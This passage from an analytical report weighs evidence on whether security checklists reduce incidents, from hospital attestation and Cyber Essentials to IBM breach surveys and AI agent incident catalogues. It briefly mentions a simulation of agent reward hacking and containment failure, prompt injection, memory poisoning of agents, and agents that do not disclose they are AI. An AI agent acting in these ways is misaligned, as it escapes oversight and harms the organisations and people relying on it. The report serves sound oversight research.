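| Malicious, by insiders | No link found | No link found |

The results suggest that attestation can accompany real improvements, even though it is the weakest grade of proof. Perhaps having to answer "YES" led some hospitals to do work they had been putting off. Accidental breaches may have risen at first because staff were learning new systems. But the programme was mainly about adopting electronic records, so the study can't isolate the effect of the security item. Evaluating an agent checklist after only a few months could also mislead. In these hospitals, an early evaluation would have overstated how well attestation prevented outside attacks and made it appear to increase accidental breaches.

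*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, is less encouraging. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches hurt compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. This may be because those hospitals already did most of what the rules required. A hospital with weak security has more to gain from a list of basic measures, and the same is probably true of companies deploying their first agent.

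A breach doesn't prove an attestation was false. Vicki Sheldon received two letters from Kettering Health System in Ohio about security breaches, and brought a whistleblower lawsuit claiming that it had wrongly attested to meaningful use of electronic health records. FierceEMR's *EHR security breach does not constitute false Meaningful Use attestation* (2016) reports that a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case because individual breaches do not necessarily make an attestation fraudulent. That is reasonable because a provider can analyse its risks, correct what it finds and still have a breach. The ruling also means that vague checklist items are hard to enforce. "We manage the agent's risks" would be much harder to prove false than "the agent cannot change bank details".

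### Payment-card rules and hindsight

Businesses that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The telecoms company Verizon has reported in its payment security research that businesses it investigated were not fully compliant at the time of their breach. Verizon also sells compliance assessments, so it benefits if customers conclude that compliance would have prevented the breaches.

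The finding would be weak evidence even without the commercial interest. Investigators who know how a thief got in can search a long, detailed standard until they find a requirement the business broke. They would very likely find one at many businesses that had no breach, too. Matching checklist items to the causes of agent incidents has the same hindsight problem. A blind review that includes businesses without breaches would help in both cases.

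Verizon's finding shows that a compliance certificate is a poor guide to a company's security on a given day. But defenders of the standard can always say that a breached company wasn't truly compliant, even if it had passed its last assessment. If only perfect compliance counts, the claim that compliance prevents breaches is almost impossible to disprove, and it gives a company little help in deciding whether to trust a "yes" on its own form.

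### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is probably the best-tested checklist of any kind. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results at eight hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, and found that deaths and complications both fell.

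Ontario later required its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared patients before and after adoption and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications. Critics replied that the hospitals had reported their own use of the checklist, and that such reports are weak evidence that teams had proper training or took the checks seriously. Later research in Scotland, where the checklist was part of a national safety programme, linked it to fewer deaths after surgery.

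If the critics are right, the checklist works when it leads people to talk to each other, and under a mandate people can tick the boxes without talking. The accountant's approvals have the same problem. But the critics could be wrong. The first study compared its eight hospitals only with their own past, so some of the improvement may have had other causes, and the Scottish programme included other safety measures. Anyone who blames every disappointing result on poor use of the checklist is making the same argument as the defenders of PCI DSS. To settle the matter, researchers have to observe how teams use the checklist and record this before they know how the patients fared.

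The lesson about quality of use and the need for training probably carry over to agents. But agents, unlike surgical patients, face attackers who can study the checklist and look for a step it leaves out, so even a checklist that people use well may become less effective over time. Incidents are also harder to count than surgical deaths, which hospitals record whether or not anyone used the checklist. Companies can easily miss a data leak, so a study of agents like the one in Ontario could show no change in reported incidents even if the checklist had worked.

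Surgical teams also repeat their checks at every operation, with the patient in front of them, whereas a company may complete an agent's launch form only once. The closest equivalent for the invoice agent would be a short check before each batch of payments by someone with the invoices open.

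## What is known about compliance and incidents among organisations that run agents

No published study appears to compare organisations that follow a security checklist for AI agents with organisations that don't. Such a comparison would be the most direct way to find out whether the checklist prevents incidents. People instead cite surveys of companies that have already had a breach, judgements about past incidents, simulations and public catalogues.

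### What a direct comparison would need

To judge whether compliance reduces incidents, researchers would need incident rates for compliant and non-compliant companies, using the same definition of an incident and a known number of agents. Suppose 20 of 1,000 compliant companies and 40 of 1,000 others each have one incident in a year. If each compliant company runs one agent and each of the others runs five, the compliant companies have half as many incidents per company but more per agent (2 per 100 agents against 0.8).

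Both groups must also be equally good at noticing incidents. If the true incident rate is 2% for compliant companies and 4% for the others, but compliant companies notice 80% of their incidents and the others only 40%, both groups report 1.6% and the checklist appears to have no effect.

Before any incidents happen, researchers should also record which companies comply, so that hindsight doesn't influence who is counted as compliant. The companies that comply should otherwise be similar to those that don't, because companies that complete checklists probably have more security staff, who would prevent some incidents even without a checklist.

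### IBM's survey of breached companies

IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) covers 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. About 78 of them (13%) had a breach involving AI. Of those, about 76 (97%, a widely quoted figure) said they had no AI access controls, which are roughly limits on who can use an AI system and what it can reach.

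IBM concludes that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached". It reports that 97% of organisations with an AI breach had no access limits, but this doesn't support the conclusion without the share of unbreached organisations that also had none. If that share were also 97%, organisations with and without access limits would have the same breach rate.

| Organisations without access limits | Breach rate without limits | Breach rate with limits |
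|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 97 of 500 (19.4%) | 3 of 500 (0.6%) |
| 970 of 1,000 | 97 of 970 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| 990 of 1,000 | 97 of 990 (9.8%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The 97% is the same in every row, but the limits look very effective in the first, useless in the second and harmful in the third.

Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* reports that 37% of the Indian organisations in IBM's survey had AI access controls, so 63% did not. If that share applied to all 600 organisations in the survey, about 20% of those without controls had an AI breach, compared with about 1% of those with them. That gap would be worth investigating, but India supplied only about 54 of the organisations, and after a breach people may well decide that the controls they had were inadequate. Companies that avoided breaches are missing from both groups, so the true gap could be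 larger or smaller.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the interviews independently, but IBM sponsored the survey and analysed the results. IBM also sells security products, so it has an interest in the findings. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* states that the sampling was not scientific and that margins of error cannot be calculated from it. The survey also covers AI in general and counts only events that put records at risk of exposure, so it would exclude a case where an agent renewed an unwanted subscription.

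In the survey, 17% of the organisations that had an AI incident, about 13 of them, reported prompt injection. Wang and colleagues found only two cases among 72 public incidents with real harm. The samples differ too much for a proper comparison, and respondents may use the term "prompt injection" loosely, but the survey gives some support to the suspicion that many successful injections never become public.

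IBM also asked about strict approval processes for AI deployments, which are close to a launch checklist. Of the 37% of organisations with an AI governance policy, 45% had such a process, or about 100 organisations. IBM's chapter on AI governance gives no breach rate for them, although IBM could presumably calculate one from its survey answers. The chapter associates AI governance policies with breaches that cost about $147,000 less, or roughly 3% of the average. Even if that difference is real, it concerns the cost of a breach rather than how often breaches happen.

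The 2026 survey has the same gap. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that the share of these companies without such controls fell from 97% to 92%. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that the survey covered 602 organisations, again all breached, and that more than 20% reported a breach targeting AI. IBM recruits different organisations each year, so changes from the previous survey are not good evidence of a trend.

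### Judgements, simulations and catalogues

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) reviews 52 public incidents involving agents and language models, and classes 40 of them (77%) as fully preventable by safeguards such as permission checks and sandboxes. That classification is a judgement about what would have happened, and the paper argues for those safeguards. The sample also includes no organisations that had the safeguards, whether or not they had an incident.

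*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) uses a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. Agents with weak safeguards caused an outside incident in about 2.5% of simulated runs. Layered safeguards gave the lowest incident rate in all 300 variations of the model's coefficients, so the ranking doesn't depend on one exact set of numbers. But the simulation has to assume how safeguards affect incidents, so it can't provide independent evidence that they work.

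A catalogue of real events can also mislead. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, report that, among records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those for fully autonomous agents involved real harm, against 8% for agents that needed a person's approval. This gap is not strong evidence for the checklist item on human approval, because only two of the records for agents that needed approval describe accidents or attacks in real use. Nearly all the others are researchers' demonstrations or reported weaknesses, which seldom have victims.

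Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or the effect of safeguards. They left safeguard performance out of their analysis because public reports too rarely describe it. Even a complete list of incidents would therefore be of little use for judging whether checklists reduce incidents, unless it also recorded which organisations had complied with one.

### What developers disclose about testing

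A company that buys an agent depends partly on the developer's tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be the latest edition, covers public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

| What the public information contained | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
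| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

The online AI Agent Index reports that developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. A report on the model alone doesn't cover the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

Some disclosures have too little detail to be useful. HubSpot, which sells business software, had an outside firm carry out a penetration test, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results.

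The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments, so a developer with no tests listed may still have run some privately. We can also infer little about incidents from disclosure. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight safety topics, while Manus, a general-purpose agent, had information on just one. Both were among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. We can't tell which has the better record without knowing how many people use each product and how many researchers look for flaws in it.

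### Why incidents and agents go uncounted

Few laws require companies to report agent incidents. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that this article applies from August 2026, but that later amendments postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent that processes invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk. A provider also doesn't have to report that an attacker took control of its agent if no serious harm followed.

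People affected by an incident may not know that an agent caused it. In Staufer and colleagues' index, 21 of the 30 agents have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. If one of these agents placed a wrong order, the shop might record it as a customer's mistake.

Even a report that names the product may not identify the model, because nine of the agents let customers choose between models from several developers. To compare similar deployments, a researcher would need to know the model, its version and the agent's settings, which a news story is unlikely to include.

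There also appears to be no public count of agents in use. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but this figure groups companies trying out one agent with companies running hundreds. Researchers would also have to decide whether to measure incidents per agent or per action. Incidents per action may be more informative, because an agent that makes 8,000 payments a month has many more chances to cause harm than one that drafts a weekly summary.

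### What an incident report should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and companies, including Microsoft and IBM, for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026). They found no security reporting standard for agents and proposed 17 elements that a report should cover, including the agent's messages and reasoning, its data sources, everything it read or changed, its identity, and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task.

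For several elements, the report would record both what the design allowed and what happened. For the invoice agent, it would list every tool the agent could use, the calls it made and the responses it received. It would also state how much autonomy the agent was supposed to have and how much it had at the time. An investigator could then distinguish a payment that bypassed approval from one that an accountant had approved.

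The proposal concentrates on attacks but says the description of the agent could also serve for other incidents. This matters because most of the real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue involved no attacker. The proposal's table has no separate entry for the model's version or for the safeguards the organisation had confirmed before launch. Adding a copy of the completed checklist would take little effort, and without it researchers couldn't use the reports to compare compliant organisations with others.

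Such detailed reports could expose personal data and trade secrets, and an attacker might target a company to force it to disclose confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from what it discloses, and suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of written accounts. They also worry that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for attacks that build up slowly, such as planting false notes in an agent's memory.

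Companies also need a reason to report honestly. The authors point to European aviation, where the law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and protects those who report from punishment. A similar scheme seems sensible for agents, especially for near misses, which companies could otherwise keep to themselves. But the 17 elements are a preliminary proposal based on expert opinion, and the authors leave open which should be mandatory.

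### How many organisations a study would need

Suppose 4% of non-compliant organisations have an incident each year, and compliance lowers this to 2%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of organisations needed in each group is approximately:

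n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 4% and 2%, n is about 1,140 per group, so the study needs about 2,280 organisations in total. The expected number of incidents is only about 46 in one group and 23 in the other.

Less favourable assumptions raise the number quickly:

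| Assumption | Rates compared | Organisations in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance halves incidents | 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| Both groups miss half of their incidents | 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 30% of "compliant" organisations gave false answers | 4% and 2.6% | 2,550 |
| Compliance prevents only a quarter of incidents | 4% and 3% | 5,300 |
| Incidents are ten times rarer | 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 |

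IBM's 600 organisations would be too few for any of these, even if the survey included organisations without a breach. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent. Most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so one flaw could affect many organisations at once. The study would then need more organisations than the table lists.

A company that completes a checklist and has no incidents for a year has learned very little about whether the checklist worked. At an annual incident rate of 4%, it would have had a 96% chance of no incidents even without the checklist.

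### Who could collect the data

Insurers probably come closest to having the data a study needs, because they know how many policies they have sold, what applicants said about their safeguards, and who later made a claim. However, applicants may overstate their safeguards to get cheaper cover, and small incidents may never lead to a claim. A study would also need customers who don't comply, for comparison, and AIUC may have few uncertified customers.

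Cloud providers can count the agents on their platforms and check some settings directly, such as network limits and how long credentials last, without relying on customers' answers. But a provider can't easily tell that a payment went to the wrong vendor, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its own safeguards work. Regulators could require incident reports and protect the companies that file them, but they would also have to find out how many agents companies use, including companies with no incidents to report.

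Combining these sources would not remove the differences between careful and careless companies. A cloud provider introducing a new safeguard, such as a default limit on payments, could address this by switching it on for a randomly chosen half of its customers and giving it to the rest a year later. Insurers or an independent researcher could then count incidents in both halves without knowing which customers had the limit. This would test one safeguard instead of a whole checklist, but a large provider could probably find 2,280 customers, and the comparison would not depend on them filling in a form truthfully.

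## Whether older security checklists reduced breaches

Far more organisations have followed security checklists for ordinary computer systems than for AI agents, and for much longer, so any effect of the older checklists on breaches should be easier to find. But the evidence that they reduced breaches is weaker than some official statements suggest, mainly because organisations that comply tend to differ in other ways from those that don't.

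### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government certification scheme that began in 2014. It requires firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it off, and an assessor reviews it. Cyber Essentials Plus adds an independent technical test. Both certificates expire after a year.

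The five safeguards came from investigations of real attacks. *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (Anne W, 2024) describes how a forerunner of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) studied attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but their techniques were not new, and the investigators concluded that one or more of the five safeguards would have stopped them. This is a good way to write a short checklist, because every item addresses something attackers have done. But the investigators already knew how each attack had happened, so their conclusion doesn't show how many attacks the safeguards prevent once organisations adopt them.

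A 2015 study by Such and colleagues found that the five safeguards dealt with 99% of the known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, according to Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). This is good evidence that the safeguards work against software flaws when they are in place, but not that organisations keep them in place or answer the questionnaire truthfully. The study also compared these results with a system that had none of the safeguards, where all of the vulnerabilities remained, and few real organisations have no firewall, no access limits and no updates.

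### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

The scheme's best-known result is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Anne W attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification, but gives no sample size, method or adjustment for differences between the groups. Pye Tait Consulting cites an earlier figure of 80%, based on claims in 2022, from the NCSC's 2023 annual review, which compared certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy.

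Officials have treated the 92% figure as proof. In an October 2024 speech, the UK's cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited it and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security. A later UK government press release reports 92% fewer claims, "proving it works". The NCSC attributes the result to organisations with "the Cyber Essentials controls in place". This group differs from certified organisations, because a company can have all five controls without a certificate.

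Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches. Certified organisations get the insurance at no extra cost, so some may forget they have it or not bother to claim for a small loss. The organisations in the comparison presumably chose to buy their cover, perhaps because they expected to need it. Either difference would make certification look more effective than it is.

The change from 80% to 92% is another reason for caution. Certified organisations' claim rate fell from 20% of the others' rate to 8%, yet Anne W writes that the basic set of safeguards has stayed the same since the launch. Perhaps there are so few claims that the figure varies a lot from year to year, or the insurer's customers changed.

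### When careful organisations choose to certify

Even with perfect records of breaches, a certificate that prevents nothing could appear to work. Suppose half of 10,000 companies are careful and half are careless. Each year, 2% of the careful companies and 8% of the careless ones have a breach, with or without a certificate. But 80% of the careful companies get the certificate, compared with 10% of the careless ones.

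| Companies | Breaches among certified | Breaches among uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Careless | 40 of 500 (8%) | 360 of 4,500 (8%) |
| All | 120 of 4,500 (2.7%) | 380 of 5,500 (6.9%) |

Certified companies are 61% less likely to have a breach, although the certificate had no effect on breaches. Comparing careful certified companies with careful uncertified ones would show this, but an insurer may not know which companies are careful.

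This kind of selection would have to be very strong to produce a 92% gap by itself. Even if every certified company were careful and every other company careless, the careful companies would need a claim rate 12.5 times lower (1 ÷ 0.08), which seems a large difference between companies with the same insurance policy. For an 80% gap, the rate would need to be 5 times lower. But selection could combine with other biases. If certified companies were also half as likely to claim after the same breach, a 6.25-fold difference would be enough to produce the 92% gap. I therefore think the scheme prevents some breaches, but probably fewer than 92% of them.

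Other differences between certified and uncertified organisations could hide a real effect. About 31% of large businesses hold a certificate, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff, and large businesses have more for attackers to target. Many organisations also certify because they have to. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of those with a current or past certificate said they first got one mainly because government contracts required it.

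Those contracts could provide a better test. Researchers could compare how a company's claims changed after a contract first required it to certify with how claims changed over the same years at similar companies with no such contract. A company that certifies only to win a contract is less likely to have become more careful at the same time for some other reason.

### What certified organisations report

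For the government's impact evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations with a current or past certificate and 516 that had never had one, mostly about their understanding and confidence. It did not count attacks, explaining that an organisation may never have had a successful attack or may not want to disclose one.

Of organisations with a current or past certificate, 82% were confident that the safeguards protect against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. But organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security. Pye Tait Consulting thinks many of them were overconfident, partly because certified organisations said in interviews that the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. The certified group was more worried about a successful attack, rating its concern at 5.8 out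 of 10, compared with 3.7 for the never-certified group. People who worry more may take better precautions, but they may also notice and report more incidents, so a simple count of incidents could make their security look worse.

Uncertified organisations are probably less confident than the comparison group suggests. Only 6% of those contacted by phone took part, and some declined because they didn't feel able to talk about cyber security. Certification companies passed on the survey link to the certified group, so the response rate for that group is unknown.

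Organisations with a certificate also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five safeguards anyway. If so, the scheme caused little of any reduction in breaches, even if the safeguards work well. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that these organisations were overconfident here too. One result supports this: of 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, a much broader information security standard, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five requirements. A short list of specific requirements can apparently reveal gaps at organisations that already have a more demanding certificate.

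The minister also said that organisations that require their suppliers to get certified "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". In the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed a reduction in incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risks, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge. The minister may have based this claim on other evidence.

The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that attacks in Britain were at record highs when the government declared the Cyber Essentials scheme a success. This is weak evidence against the scheme, because fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate. Even if certification stopped every attack on them, the national total would barely change. Certification has grown since. The UK government reported 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June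 2025, but that is still a tiny number compared with more than 5 million organisations.

### Sarbanes-Oxley assessments

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a US law passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires listed companies to assess their "internal controls", the procedures that keep financial reports accurate. Section 302 requires managers to report on these procedures themselves, while section 404 requires a review supervised by outside auditors. Some of the procedures concern computer systems, but most concern accounting.

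Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, compared the assessments of 3,398 listed companies with 213 publicly reported breaches at 184 of them, from 2005 to 2015. Westland concluded that breaches were about 8.5% more frequent after a negative section 404 assessment and 2.9% less frequent when managers reported effective procedures.

The paper's results do not support those conclusions. Both estimates are small enough that they could be due to chance. The model explains 0.66% of the variation in the time between breaches, which the text misreports as "around 2/3". The regression estimates that the next breach came 175 days sooner at companies with a positive section 404 assessment, but the summary of the results wrongly reports it as 175 days later.

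Westland also reports that auditors gave negative assessments in "100%" of card fraud cases and about a third of breaches by insiders. These percentages appear to be regression estimates that the paper treats as shares of breaches. Only the estimate for card fraud is statistically significant, and the full dataset has just 12 card fraud cases. With eight kinds of breach and four measures of the company's procedures, one or two significant results would be expected by chance. The assessments had almost no predictive value for hacking and malware.

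Even a clear association would be hard to interpret, because by industry estimates only 3% to 30% of breaches become public. Westland also could not determine whether weak procedures led to breaches or breaches led to stricter assessments. The study therefore provides no evidence that these assessments reduce breaches, but it isn't strong evidence that security checklists fail either, because the auditors mostly examined accounting.

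Some earlier research that Westland cites is more useful for judging attestations. In 90% of cases where auditors found a company's procedures ineffective, managers had reported them as effective for the same period. The research also found that most companies that had to correct earlier accounts had previously claimed effective procedures. The second finding, like IBM's 97% figure, means little without a comparison group, since by 2009 only about 2% of all section 404 assessments were negative.

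### Fifteen organisations before and after

Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues report in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) that incidents fell by an average of 35% at 15 organisations. They devised a score for how likely an organisation is to have an incident and used it to choose improvements, such as registering unknown devices, removing unnecessary administrator accounts, logging more activity and installing updates faster. They therefore tested a programme of measuring risk and fixing weaknesses rather than a fixed checklist.

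An incident counted only if it required a formal response. The totals below add up the results for each sector.

| Sector | Organisations | Incidents in six months before | Incidents in six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4 | 69 | 65 | −6% |
| Healthcare | 3 | 80 | 43 | −46% |
| Manufacturing | 4 | 117 | 67 | −43% |
| Higher education | 2 | 61 | 34 | −44% |
| Public administration | 2 | 79 | 40 | −49% |

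Each of the four finance organisations had one fewer incident than before. Corona-Fraga and colleagues think they had less to improve because their security was already strong, partly to satisfy regulators. That is plausible, and it would mean the 35% average is a poor guide for any particular organisation.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall could have happened anyway. Organisations often seek help after an unusually bad period, and the next period tends to be closer to normal. For example, a company that averages 20 incidents every six months, but sometimes has 12 and sometimes 28, is more likely to call in consultants after a period with 28. If the number then returns to 20, the consultants can report a 29% reduction even if they changed nothing. Corona-Fraga and colleagues selected only organisations that had made or planned improvements and do not say whether a bad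 period prompted them, so this effect could have influenced the results.

Changes in logging make the counts harder to compare. Outside finance, fewer than half of devices had logging at the start, and in one public organisation fewer than 10% did. Afterwards, coverage was above 85% everywhere. Better logging usually reveals more incidents, which may be one reason the hospitals with more security technology also reported more breaches. If that happened here, the true fall was larger than 35%. But better logging may also let staff deal with a problem before it needs a formal response, which would lower the count even if just as many attacks got in. The finance organisations had the best logging at the start and the smallest falls, so the change in logging could explain part of the difference between sectors.

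Corona-Fraga and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and add that any organised effort to find and fix weaknesses might have worked as well as their score. They recommend having organisations start the programme at different times, so that those still waiting can serve as a comparison group and every organisation eventually gets help. The order should be random, because otherwise the organisations in the most trouble would probably start first.

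### Which safeguards look most useful

None of these studies shows which safeguards work best. Cyber Essentials requires all five of its controls, so the insurance figures can't show whether updates matter more than firewalls. The 15 organisations also changed several things at once.

Corona-Fraga and colleagues' scores are the closest thing to a ranking. Organisations that made larger cuts in what an attacker could reach, for example by registering devices and removing administrator accounts, tended to have larger falls in incidents (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match). Larger improvements in logging went with faster responses (0.70), which makes sense because logs record attacks but don't block them.

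However, the link with fewer incidents depends heavily on the difference between finance and the other sectors. Among the 11 organisations outside finance, the correlation calculated from the published scores drops to about 0.46, which could easily be chance in such a small group. One finance organisation is also a clear exception, as its incidents fell only from 20 to 19 even though it increased its registered devices from 68 to 400 and cut its administrator accounts from 45 to 16.

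At most, reducing access seems to have slightly better support for preventing incidents, and logging for shortening them. This evidence doesn't justify dropping any item from an agent checklist.

The Cyber Essentials insurer may already have the data to compare claims from organisations with the basic and Plus certificates. Both certificates require the same five safeguards, but an independent assessor tests them for Plus. If Plus holders made far fewer claims than basic holders of similar size and sector, that would suggest that false or careless answers reduce the value of the basic certificate. Some selection bias would remain because more careful organisations may choose Plus, but both groups chose to certify.

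### How far this applies to agents

Cyber Essentials is meant to stop common attacks from the internet, but 62 of the 72 real incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue had no attacker. If the 92% figure is entirely due to the safeguards and would apply equally to attacks on agents, but the safeguards do nothing about accidents, they would prevent about 9 of the 10 incidents with an attacker, or 13% of all 72.

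This estimate may be too low, because the catalogue probably misses many attacks, and restricting access can also limit the damage from accidents. The other four safeguards would help much less with accidents. A firewall doesn't block a payment the agent is allowed to make, and a security update can fix a flaw in the harness but won't stop the agent from choosing the wrong recipient.

The 99% result for known vulnerabilities also doesn't apply to prompt injection, because no update removes it. The checklist item "install all updates" therefore covers much less of the risk for an agent than for a web server.

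Sarbanes-Oxley is in some ways a closer model for an invoice agent, because its procedures are supposed to catch ordinary mistakes as well as fraud. But Westland looked only at security breaches, and an agent's wrong payment usually isn't one. A more relevant study would count reversed payments before and after companies introduced a particular safeguard, such as a second approval for changed bank details. Finance departments already record reversed payments, so researchers would depend less on companies noticing and disclosing breaches.

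The method used to design Cyber Essentials may apply to AI agents better than its results do. Its designers investigated real attacks, found a few weaknesses that kept recurring, and wrote a short list of requirements. Someone could do the same with agent incidents, starting with the two largest groups in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. The list would probably need revising more often than Cyber Essentials, because the mix of recorded agent cases changed considerably between 2025 and 2026, whereas attackers exploited the same basic weaknesses in ordinary systems for a decade.
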